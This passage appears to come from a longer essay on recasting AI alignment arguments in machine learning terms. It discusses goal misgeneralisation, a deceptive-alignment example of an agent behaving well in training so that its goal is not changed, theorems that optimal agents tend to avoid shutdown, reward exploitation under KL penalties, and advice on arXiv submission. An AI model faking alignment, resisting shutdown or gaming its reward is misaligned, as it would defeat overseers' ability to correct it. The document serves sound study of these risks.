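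Langosco and colleagues tried the definition in a small grid world, where they could compute both sums, and it worked. A policy that went to the goal's old location counted as an agent with probability 0.9999, while a policy that got stuck after its starting point changed counted as one with probability 0.0674. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they did not do it for CoinRun, where the evidence is behaviour that readers can watch and count.

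| | Inner misalignment (Hubinger and colleagues) | Goal misgeneralisation (Langosco and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The objective that a learned optimiser uses in its search differs from the one used to train it | In a changed environment, the agent earns low reward but acts capably, as if optimising a different reward |
| Where to look | The network's internal computation | The agent's behaviour |
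| Must the network search internally? | Yes | No |
| Must the environment change? | No | Yes |
| Must a failure have happened? | No | Yes |

Langosco and colleagues first called their subject "objective robustness failure", a term from the forums. They switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, because it avoided confusion with badly specified rewards and gave the field a single term for the phenomenon. The new term also relates the phenomenon to a problem machine learning researchers already study, the failure of models to generalise beyond their training data.

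Shah and colleagues extended the idea to any learning system, with or without rewards. Under their definition, the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal and not the intended one. They state that the system need not represent any goal internally. In one of their examples, they showed the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities. When then given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour fits the goal of asking the user at least one question.

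Gopher's question is very different from what worried Hubinger and colleagues. The two papers that established the newer term, "goal misgeneralisation", also disagree about how it relates to mesa-optimisation. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimisation as a type of goal misgeneralisation, while Langosco and colleagues call the two "distinct behaviors" because either can occur without the other.

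### Ngo's verdict and the replies

Ngo now thinks that most translation of this kind was a mistake. He published *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* on 24 February 2026; "ontology" here means the set of concepts a field uses to describe its subject. He recalls that making an alignment concept acceptable to machine learning researchers before there was compelling evidence took a lot of work and brought little reward. The researchers raised objections that seemed like nitpicking, partly because the two groups thought in different terms and partly, he believes, because the researchers were looking for reasons to reject the conclusion. Even those who accepted a concept rarely thought through its consequences.

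Alignment researchers, meanwhile, wasted time and sometimes confused themselves. Ngo gives goal misgeneralisation as an example of the confusion, and an attempt to formalise instrumental convergence as an example of effort that wasn't very useful. He also now thinks less of his own ICLR paper, and considers it a significant mistake that he and the funder Open Philanthropy pushed so hard for engagement with machine learning's concepts. He thinks new ideas need protection from such criticism until they are stronger. He concedes that machine learning researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to connect their work with existing literature.

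Ngo is equally critical of weak-to-strong generalisation, a line of research OpenAI published in 2023. The experiments train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Ngo thought the work unpromising because it stayed within machine learning's concepts. He criticised it inside OpenAI at the time and regrets not doing so publicly. One commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* had the impression that the framing was meant to let machine learning researchers contribute to alignment, and thought that this had, somewhat predictably, not worked out. Neither Ngo nor the commenter says how many researchers took up the problem or what they found. The experiments do leave out the important case where the stronger model has a reason to mislead its supervisor.

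Ngo praises outsiders who understand language models in terms of the personas the models adopt, and suggests that Anthropic is only now adopting the idea. One commenter strongly disagreed, describing Anthropic's recent persona work as largely an effort to make the idea legible to less convinced labs and perhaps to find its limits by experiment. The same commenter rejected the suggestion that researchers must settle what "alignment" means before they can use working concepts such as scheming. The commenter who had discussed weak-to-strong generalisation dismissed the persona work as unfalsifiable "just so stories", an objection a machine learning reviewer would be likely to make. Another writer, who was trying to bring ideas from cognitive science into alignment, reported that projects stopped because there was no realistic way to reach an audience.

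Ngo's account is valuable because he took part in much of what he describes, but he can't show what would have happened without the translation. In support of his view, he credits a talk by Ajeya Cotra, who wrote about situational awareness in the alignment community's own terms, with leading Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to take the concept seriously. But he grants that putting one idea into machine learning terms, as "out-of-context reasoning", has probably helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments. One of these, cited by Ngo and colleagues, found that some language models change their outputs to match AI systems described in their training data, even without sample outputs to copy.

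Researchers could produce that effect in models they already had. Translation probably works best in such cases and worst when the feared behaviour needs a system that doesn't exist yet, because the translator then has to substitute something that present systems do.

### A test for loss

Three questions help to detect such a substitution:

1. Does the new statement still cover the case that caused the worry?
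2. Has a word kept its place in the argument but changed its definition?
3. Would refuting the new claim refute the old one?

Much of the worry about goal misgeneralisation came from what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that nobody changes its goal. In their example, developers train an agent to reach corner A of a small grid, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It plays two episodes in training and three afterwards. If it goes to B in a training episode, training replaces its objective with A, so it reaches B only once. If it waits, going to A in both training episodes, it can reach B three times afterwards. With m episodes after training, waiting is the better strategy whenever m > 1, provided the agent knows how the training works and cares about later episodes.

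This agent earns full reward during training, so it shows no goal misgeneralisation there. It fails after training, but the grid is unchanged, and the definition of Langosco and colleagues requires a changed environment. They acknowledge this gap, noting that mesa-optimisation may lead to deception even without such a change. Shah and colleagues include a deceptive system among their hypothetical examples, and it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one throughout training. Their definition would apply to it only once its behaviour departed from the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues recover more of the original case by treating the move from training to deployment as a change that a system could detect. The answer to the first question is therefore "only in part".

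In 2019, "goal" meant an objective that a network used in its own search. By 2022, it meant whatever objective best fitted the agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had also defined this second kind of objective, but had kept it separate under the name "behavioral objective". The new definition includes Gopher's needless question, which nobody has shown to involve search, but excludes a misaligned optimiser that has not yet misbehaved.

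Ngo argues that inner misalignment is a problem mainly because "correct generalization" is not well defined, and he objects to the word "misgeneralize" because it implies otherwise. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates his point. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training favoured shape over colour, and the researchers call this goal misgeneralisation only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Still, Ngo's objection applies more to the name than to the papers. Shah and colleagues say plainly that the problem arises because the training data fit several goals, and they stipulate which one is intended.

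In logical terms, the third question is whether the old claim O implies the new claim N, because only then would refuting N refute O. Suppose O is "some advanced system will have an inner objective that its developers did not intend", and N is "some advanced system will competently pursue the wrong goal when we test it in new environments". A deceptive system that recognised the tests and passed them all would make O true and N false. O therefore does not imply N, and a perfect record on the tests would not refute O. Testing the system in every situation it will ever encounter would close most of the gap between the two claims, but nobody could finish those tests before releasing it.

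Confirming the new claim also doesn't confirm the old one. The CoinRun agent ran right, but that doesn't show that anything inside it represented running right as an objective. The experiment does show that a correct reward in training doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour elsewhere. The old argument needs that premise, which is no longer merely speculative.

The difference matters for judging remedies. According to its full title, the 2023 paper on CoinRun solves goal misgeneralisation. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about reward there, and reportedly generalised correctly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same game to study agents that ask an expert for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. Either method might help with systems that are mistaken about their task. A deceptive system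 would already know what its developers wanted, and being better at noticing unfamiliar situations would help it tell when to stop behaving well.

A restatement that fails the test can still make a good paper if its authors tell readers which part of the worry it leaves out. Langosco and colleagues did this in one clause, writing that "our work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

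## Turning an argument into a theorem

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and watched what their agents did. Much conceptual work is about systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can run that kind of experiment on them. A theorem can still apply to these systems if they satisfy its assumptions.

Even a reviewer who regards AI takeover as science fiction can check a theorem's proof line by line and, if it is correct, must accept that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. They can still dispute whether the assumptions describe real systems, but that is a smaller dispute than the original one. A researcher at DeepMind told Alex Turner, lead author of the best-known theorem in this area, that a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for machine learning colleagues than Stephen Omohundro's informal *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

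### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with different goals tend to share subgoals such as survival and acquiring resources. Sceptics replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) looked for a version of the claim that doesn't involve instincts.

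They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected value of

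R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through.

Suppose that an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to a final state A, where it stays for ever. Going right takes it to a junction J, from which it can move on to B, C or D and then stay there for ever. After removing the common starting reward and a common factor, the best totals for the two actions are:

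left: R(A)

right: (1 − γ)R(J) + γ × max{R(B), R(C), R(D)}

Now let the rewards be independent draws from one continuous distribution, to represent complete ignorance of the agent's goal. If γ is close to 1, the junction's reward hardly matters, and the agent should head for whichever final state has the highest reward. The four final states are equally likely to have the highest reward, and three are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With n final states on the right, the probability would be n/(n + 1). If γ is close to 0, only the next state's reward matters, and the probability falls to 1/2.

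The theorem does not depend on drawing rewards at random. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 10 on the right. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case of no discounting. Roughly, if relabelling states turns the long-run outcomes available on one side into a subset of those on the other, then in every orbit at least as many rearrangements favour the larger side as favour the smaller. The paper uses "most" in this sense. A second result holds at every discount rate but requires a closer match between the two sides.

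To connect options with power, they define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward obtainable from s under a given reward function, and E averages over reward functions. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, state A has power 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has power 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

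This applies to safety because shutdown can be treated as a final state like A. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually reach many others, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, going left into a ghost ends the game, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

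The action with more power can still be less likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one action leads towards three final states and has power 3/4, while another leads to only two of those three and has power 2/3. The first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals. The paper's title is a fair summary when choosing one path closes off the other, but it doesn't hold in every environment.

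### Optimal is not trained

Turner and colleagues cautioned in their conclusion that the results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power, since learned policies are rarely optimal and in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment. They only conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. One reader still complained that the title could suggest that the paper proved a core argument for existential risk. Another had found a counterexample to an earlier version's claim that power-seeking is "always robustly instrumental". Turner agreed that the sentence was poorly worded and rewrote the abstract to stress the symmetries that the proof requires.

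Richard Ngo, whose paper the previous section described, had a deeper objection. He argued that the danger in the informal argument comes from what an agent does after training, when it pursues whatever goals it has acquired, and that those goals may be distributed quite differently from reward functions. For instance, neural networks might learn to follow rules much more readily than they learn to plan towards outcomes. Ngo also thought that an optimal policy in a realistic environment would be an impossibly large cheat sheet, and that researchers would learn little about intelligence by studying it. Turner answered that the optimal agent was like a physicist's spherical cow, a simple case to understand before adding complications.

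Turner later conceded most of this. He told Ngo that failing to listen had been "a serious error" that made his work much less useful. He now says the 2021 paper treats reward as the thing a trained agent tries to obtain, when it is a signal that adjusts the network during training. He thinks the theorems may still be informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function. He remains proud of the mathematics but has added disclaimers to the paper, and he hesitated to share its sequel for fear of reinforcing misguided worries about utility maximisers. In his later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he warns that some policy proposals from lobbyists and researchers in Washington seemed to rest on unsound arguments, though he mainly criticises a different counting argument, about deceptive alignment.

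The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption that the decision-maker is optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from the first set to the second if some fixed rearrangement of θ makes it choose the second set whenever it would have chosen the first. If n rearrangements do this and no two ever yield the same parameter, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour the second set as favour the first. In the example with four final states, swapping the reward of A with that of B, C or D gives n = 3, which recovers the ratio of 18 to 6.

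The two researchers apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that is difficult for AI because rewards are rare. A player who picks the first move greedily by reward can go down or choose one of four other actions, so n = 4. They also speculate that training algorithms in general are likely to be retargetable, because developers want algorithms they can direct at many different tasks.

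A drawback of this generality is that a procedure that picks final states at random also counts as retargetable. Given a ghost, a cherry and an apple, it survives two times out of three because two of the options are fruits. Calling this a tendency to seek power stretches the meaning of "seek", since nothing in the procedure aims at survival. The theorem also still counts the parameters that produce a behaviour, which doesn't show which parameters developers will choose. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), acknowledges the remaining condition: the prediction holds insofar as learned policies optimise the reward function they were trained on.

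### The philosophers' replies

Philosophers have focused on the gap between power being useful for most goals and agents being likely to pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims of increasing strength: that power increases the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

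He then argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues instead gives a reason to expect that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. This helps answer people who say we could simply pull the plug, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to disempower humanity in the first place. In the paper's sense, an agent whose goal is to save whales also "seeks power" when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

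Thorstad's sharpest objection is to the way the theorem counts states. In his thought experiment, the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

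Suppose we split state A in the earlier example into k final states, each with its own independent reward, and let the agent choose freely among them once it has gone left. The probability that going right is optimal becomes 3/(3 + k). With k = 10 it falls from 75% to 23%, although someone watching the machine might see no difference between the ten new states. An author who wants to use the theorem therefore has to defend a particular way of dividing the world into states. One defence is that a running agent can bring about outcomes that differ in ways that goals often concern, while the states of a switched-off agent barely differ. That seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about goals that the proof doesn't establish.

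Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent from facts about rearranged values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had the opposite values and robbed her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. But the helper's upbringing did not produce values at random, so these facts don't show that the helper was lucky to turn out decent. He expects an intelligent system trained on reasonably good data to learn at least that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

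Here Thorstad relies on a premise that many alignment researchers reject. He supports it partly by reporting that GPT-4o, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to infect everyone with tumours for the sake of research and gave good moral reasons. The reply shows that the model can identify what people would find acceptable, but so could the deceptive agent in the previous section. Still, he is right that the theorems cannot settle whether the premise is true, because they contain no model of how training produces values.

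The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a related conclusion in his own formal work. Tarsney (2025) reports in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favour preserving their options, but points out that disempowering humans could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also argues that deriving a troubling form of power-seeking requires substantive assumptions about the agents.

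Tarsney, responding to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism (*What power seeking theorems do not show*), thinks the sceptics go slightly too far. He notes that the earlier theorems assume agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards, and that some also assume a very particular environment. He instead uses finite decision trees and an agent that maximises expected utility, where final outcomes can have any utilities. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he considers random utility functions that favour no outcome in advance and rule out no assignment of utilities. He finds that power, on several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting.

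He also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the thesis predicts nothing. For example, suppose one option guarantees outcome x and another gives y or z with equal probability. If one outcome is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, the gamble is better for two of the three possible assignments. If one is worth 0 and the other two are worth 1, the sure thing is better for two of the three. Whether most goals favour the gamble therefore depends on whether goals typically involve one good outcome or one bad one.

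Tarsney expects the thesis to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's utilities. He defends only the thesis, which is one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and says he isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

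These replies leave the mathematics intact but narrow the claim it supports. If an agent plans competently towards some goal, and we know nothing about the goal, we should expect it to avoid being switched off when it would give up little by doing so. How often training produces such agents is an empirical question. Philosophers have also proved theorems about the design problem, such as Elliott Thornley's on the difficulty of making a useful agent that lets people shut it down.

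### When a proxy stops helping

The second case began with forum posts by Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. The rater argument is an example of this law. Kwa and Thomas found that how quickly the measure becomes useless depends on rare, extreme errors.

An answer's proxy score is X = U + E, where U is its real utility and E is the error. If we pick an answer with a very high score t, how much utility should we expect?

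If U and E are independent standard normal variables, neither differs from the other in any way that matters, so on average they contribute equally. Together they add up to t, so

E[U | X = t] = t/2

A higher score always means higher expected utility, although half of the apparent gain is an illusion.

Now consider the case where U is still normal but the error E has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. By Bayes' rule, the density of U given a score of t is proportional to φ(u) × f(t − u), where φ is the density of U and f is the density of E. Far out in a heavy tail, f is nearly flat, so when t is very large, f(t − u) is about the same for every plausible u. The score then provides almost no information about utility, and the expected utility goes back towards its overall average of 0.

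For an error that follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example with finite variance, the calculation gives:

| Score t | Expected utility, normal error | Expected utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.04 |

Raising the score from 10 to 100 makes the result worse because the error has a heavier tail than the utility. If both followed the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument would apply again and the expected utility would still be t/2.

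The published version turned this into a result about RLHF, which made it relevant to thousands of machine learning researchers. Developers who train a model on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original, or base, model. They maximise

E[X] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are: it is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). Many people hoped that the penalty would prevent the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward.

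*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, NeurIPS 2024) shows that this depends on how heavy-tailed the error is. If the error is light-tailed, optimal policies achieve arbitrarily high utility as the penalty is relaxed, but if it is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the base model.

A short calculation shows how a policy can get around the penalty. Let q be the probability that the base model produces an answer scoring at least T. Build a new policy that copies the base model most of the time but, with a small probability ε, draws its answer from that high-scoring group. The average score rises by about εT, while the KL divergence is at most ε × log(1/q). If the tail is heavy, with q = T⁻³, then setting T to a million and ε to 0.001 raises the average score by about 1,000, with a divergence of at most about 0.04. Only one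 answer in a thousand has changed, and those answers score highly because of error. Increasing T, while shrinking ε more slowly than T grows, can make the gain as large as one likes and the divergence as small as one likes. With a lighter tail, such as q = e⁻ᵀ, the divergence is roughly εT, in proportion to the gain, so a strong enough penalty can prevent this.

Kwa and colleagues then adapted an optimisation method to measure the tails of actual reward models, a kind of empirical test that the debate about power-seeking mostly lacked. The results were consistent with light-tailed error, so the alarming half of their theorem probably didn't apply to the models they tested. They argue that there is still reason to worry because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world, and future sources of reward may have them. This argument is reasonable but much less certain than the theorem.

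The theorem shows that bad policies exist and score well, but an actual training run might not find them. "Catastrophic" here means that a policy is no better on average than the base model, so if the base model is harmless, the policy need not be a catastrophe in the everyday sense.

### What capable agents must know

Arguments about dangerous AI often depend on the assumption that a capable agent will have a model of the world and use it to plan. Some machine learning researchers doubted that it would have such a model, because systems had learned to cope with new tasks without anyone building one into them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, ICLR 2024) proved that any agent that solves a decision task robustly, meaning that it adapts to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment, must have learned a causal model of the process generating its data.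 A causal model represents what would happen if someone intervened to change something. The result holds regardless of the agent's training or architecture.

Richens and Everitt followed this with *General agents contain world models* (ICML 2025), written with David Abel and Alexis Bellot. This time the agent must achieve many different multi-step goals in one environment, and the model is the set of transition probabilities of a Markov decision process.

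Such a result is possible because an agent that chooses well between goals reveals its predictions. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability p, and the agent will try it 100 times. We offer it a choice between two goals, "at most k successes" and "more than k successes", and a perfect agent picks the more likely one. If we repeat the offer for every k, the agent's choice changes at the median number of successes. This median differs from 100p by at most one, so the agent's choices reveal p to within about 0.01. Anyone who can offer the agent such choices can reconstruct the probabilities without inspecting the network's internals.

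According to *General agents contain world models*, an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception. It need not learn the transition probabilities, because it has to know which action is best but not how much better it is. The transition probabilities also do not always show which of two variables causes the other, so coping with new tasks appears to require less causal knowledge than coping with changed environments.

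In 2021 John Wentworth had already proposed, on LessWrong, looking for "selection theorems", which would show what internal structure an agent must have if a process such as training or evolution selects it for performing well across many environments. The theorems of Richens and colleagues fit that description closely, since they infer structure from performance and ignore the details of training. But they use different terms from Wentworth's, such as distributional shift, causal models and goal-conditioned agents. Machine learning already had a literature on these topics, so a reviewer could see at once which earlier results the new ones extended.

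They also had to distinguish their work from an older type of theorem. Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. An agent could satisfy those axioms even if its beliefs were absurd. They showed that when an agent succeeds at many long tasks, the model recovered from its choices must roughly match the real environment.

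The two papers establish only one premise of a longer argument about risk, and only for systems that meet a demanding standard of competence. Neither paper establishes what the agent's goals are.

### Choosing assumptions and a title

An author who has a proof can usually generalise it, but has to choose which assumptions to relax, and it's tempting to pick the easiest. Turner and Tadepalli removed optimality, which critics had attacked, but kept the parameter counting, which Thorstad's objections to the original theorem mostly target. Tarsney removed the restrictions on rewards and environments but kept expected utility maximisation, which Thorstad mentions as a separate weak point. A recent follow-up to the world-model theorem, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment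 and may choose their actions partly at random. These are sensible extensions, because few practical systems observe everything that matters, and many, including language models, act partly at random.

More general assumptions also tend to weaken the conclusion, as Tarsney's unranked options show. Sometimes it is better to keep an assumption as it is and measure whether it holds, as Kwa and colleagues did with the tails. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a derivation has no gaps, but it can't check whether shutdown is one state or ten.

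The title deserves the same care, since many people who cite a theorem will remember little else. *Catastrophic Goodhart* has a subtitle that includes its main condition, that the reward error is heavy-tailed. The other titles leave more to the reader:

| Theorem | What a hurried reader may take away | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Advanced AI will try to gain power | In environments with certain symmetries, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function that favour one side favour the side with more options |
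| Turner and Tadepalli | So will AI that falls short of optimal | The same kind of count, for any procedure whose choices change suitably when its parameters are rearranged |
| Kwa and colleagues | The usual safeguard in RLHF fails | It can fail if the reward error is heavy-tailed |
| *General agents contain world models* | Researchers can find a world model inside the network | An agent's choices among many long-term goals determine an approximate model of its environment |

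A reviewer or funder who cannot follow every step of a proof can still look for signs that it establishes less than its abstract suggests:

- The theorem also applies to something that worries nobody. If a random number generator satisfies the definition of "seeking power", the definition lacks whatever made power-seeking frightening.
- The word "most" or "typical" appears without a defence of what was counted. Try dividing one of the outcomes into ten and see whether the answer changes.
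- The conclusion says that something bad exists, while the abstract implies that training will find it.
- An ordinary word, such as "catastrophic" or "contain", has a technical definition that is much milder than its usual meaning.
- The step that connects the result to real systems begins with "we conjecture" or "we expect". Authors are entitled to conjecture, but the sentence in the abstract that depends on this step should be just as tentative.

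## Turning a forum post into something others can cite

A theorem that exists only in a forum post is hard for most academics to find and awkward to cite. The easiest remedy is to post a preprint, which in machine learning usually means a paper on arXiv. Google Scholar, which many researchers use to find papers and count citations, indexes arXiv, and each paper there has a fixed identifier and a version history.

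In 2022 a LessWrong post urged alignment researchers to put more of their forum writing on arXiv, and suggested that submission could take less than an hour if all went well. People who had tried it replied with their hours, costs and rejections. Their experience is still useful, but arXiv has since tightened two rules. In October 2025 it began requiring computer science position papers to pass peer review first, and in January 2026 a university email address stopped being enough to qualify a new author.

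### Choosing a post

Even the 2022 post recommended arXiv only for substantial pieces with an audience beyond LessWrong, such as Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after it first appeared. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, proposed a stricter rule of thumb that a post that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv. He warned that arXiv moderators had told some professors to expect rejection for papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project.

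Three hundred hours is more than seven weeks of full-time work. The most successful example in the replies, Scott Garrabrant's post classifying the ways Goodhart's law can operate, probably took less. David Manheim, who helped turn it into a paper, says the post took well under 300 hours of direct work, though much more thinking and discussion came before it. Hours are a crude measure, and it is more useful to ask whether the post contains a result that someone outside the forum would want to cite and could understand without following the links.

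arXiv has its own list of exclusions. In *Policies for specific content types* it names opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work among the things it typically does not accept. That rules out a good deal of forum writing, including most research agendas. The same policy makes an allowance that forum authors could use more. A criticism of a paper already on arXiv can appear as a "comment" without being a complete paper in itself. Each author gets one comment per paper and has to add any later points by revising it.

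### Formatting

Volunteer moderators look at each submission before arXiv releases it. One of them explained in *moderating principles* (2022) that a preprint repository exists to distribute papers, not to vet them. Moderators only check that a document meets the minimum standard for a scholarly article and belongs in its subject area. According to arXiv's description of the role in *volunteer moderators*, a typical day may involve screening ten papers in about ten minutes, so a paper's appearance matters a great deal.

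Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote a forum post on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. He printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which refused it as a "blog post", although Thomas Dietterich, one of the moderators, apparently liked the content. By then Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to typeset the post in LaTeX, the standard software for technical papers. arXiv refused that version too, without giving a reason.

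Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with a series of posts on brain-like AGI. He suspected the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of disciplines, but arXiv didn't tell him which was the problem. Another author got a Word document accepted after making it look like LaTeX. Academic formatting probably helps a lot but doesn't guarantee acceptance.

The safest course is to use the LaTeX template of a major conference, with an abstract, numbered sections and a proper bibliography. The text should have a neutral tone and define every forum term it uses. Submitting a rough version just to see what happens is unwise, because when arXiv declines a paper, it warns the authors to expect closer scrutiny next time. Authors can appeal, but arXiv may first require them to get the paper into a conventional journal.

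Language models can now do much of this conversion, but they sometimes invent references. In May 2026, Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work, 404 Media reported. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gives the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes citations to papers that don't exist and stray instructions left by the model. A forum post often has links but no bibliography, so an author who asks a model to supply one should open every reference.

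### Endorsement and subject category

A first-time author needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. The 2022 advice was to avoid this by using an academic email address, but that no longer works. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions. People who have already posted in the same section of arXiv are exempt.

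An endorser must have written several papers in the area, submitted between three months and five years earlier. Every abstract page on arXiv has a link showing which of the paper's authors qualify, so the obvious people to ask are those the new paper cites. The request should go to one person at a time, with the draft attached. An endorser only has to judge whether the paper suits the subject area, and doesn't vouch for its correctness. A coauthor who has posted on arXiv before can submit the paper instead, which probably avoids the need for an endorsement.

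A paper's arXiv subject category determines which moderators see it and which readers get it in their daily mailing. Hendrycks recommended Computers and Society (cs.CY) for conceptual and philosophical pieces and Machine Learning (cs.LG) for technical work on deep learning. He thought it a mistake to list technical work only under Artificial Intelligence (cs.AI). David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv but none in computer science, advised against adding many secondary categories, because the moderators of each one can object.

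### The hours

Holmes usually needed less than fifteen minutes to submit a paper. But a mathematician's paper is already in the right form, and most of the work for a forum author comes before the upload. Manheim and his co-authors gave figures for three conversions:

| Work | Original | Extra work for arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of Goodhart effects, from Garrabrant's post | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 hours of discussion | About 100 hours |
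| Arguments for research on the foundations of agency, from a post by Issa Rice | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours by Rice, 20 to 60 by Manheim |
| Report of a project modelling the risks of advanced AI | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, costing a couple of thousand dollars |

Manheim first guessed 50 hours for Rice's post and another 100 for the paper. Rice logged 89 hours, roughly matching the guess for the paper, but Manheim's own time brought the total for the paper and post closer to 150, which surprised him. Rice's 20 hours for the post understate the effort, since most of the reading and thinking happened during another project. Turning a short conceptual post into a paper took the two of them roughly three or four working weeks.

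Manheim thought much of this time improved the work, because it went into additional text, figures and citations. He saw no such value in adopting a scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagrams. Language models have probably made margins and diagrams much quicker to handle since 2022. The project report took little time to convert for its size because its authors skipped LaTeX and used screenshots for the diagrams.

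### The rule on position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review and been accepted by a journal or conference. The Decoder reported that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. Acceptance at a conference workshop is not enough, because arXiv says workshop review generally falls short of traditional peer review.

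arXiv's reason was a flood of such papers, many of them written with AI, that its volunteers could no longer sort through. It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, according to 404 Media, and its list of accepted content types indeed includes neither reviews nor position papers. Moderators had been letting them in at their discretion. 404 Media had at first given the impression that arXiv was refusing every computer science paper still under review, and later corrected this. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including research on the social effects of technology.

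Nothing in the announcement singles out alignment, but the rule covers a large part of conceptual alignment work. It also undercuts Hendrycks's advice, because Computers and Society belongs to the computer science section. Under the current policies, moderators would probably treat common kinds of forum post as follows:

| Forum post | Probable classification | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a proof, or an experiment | Research article | arXiv |
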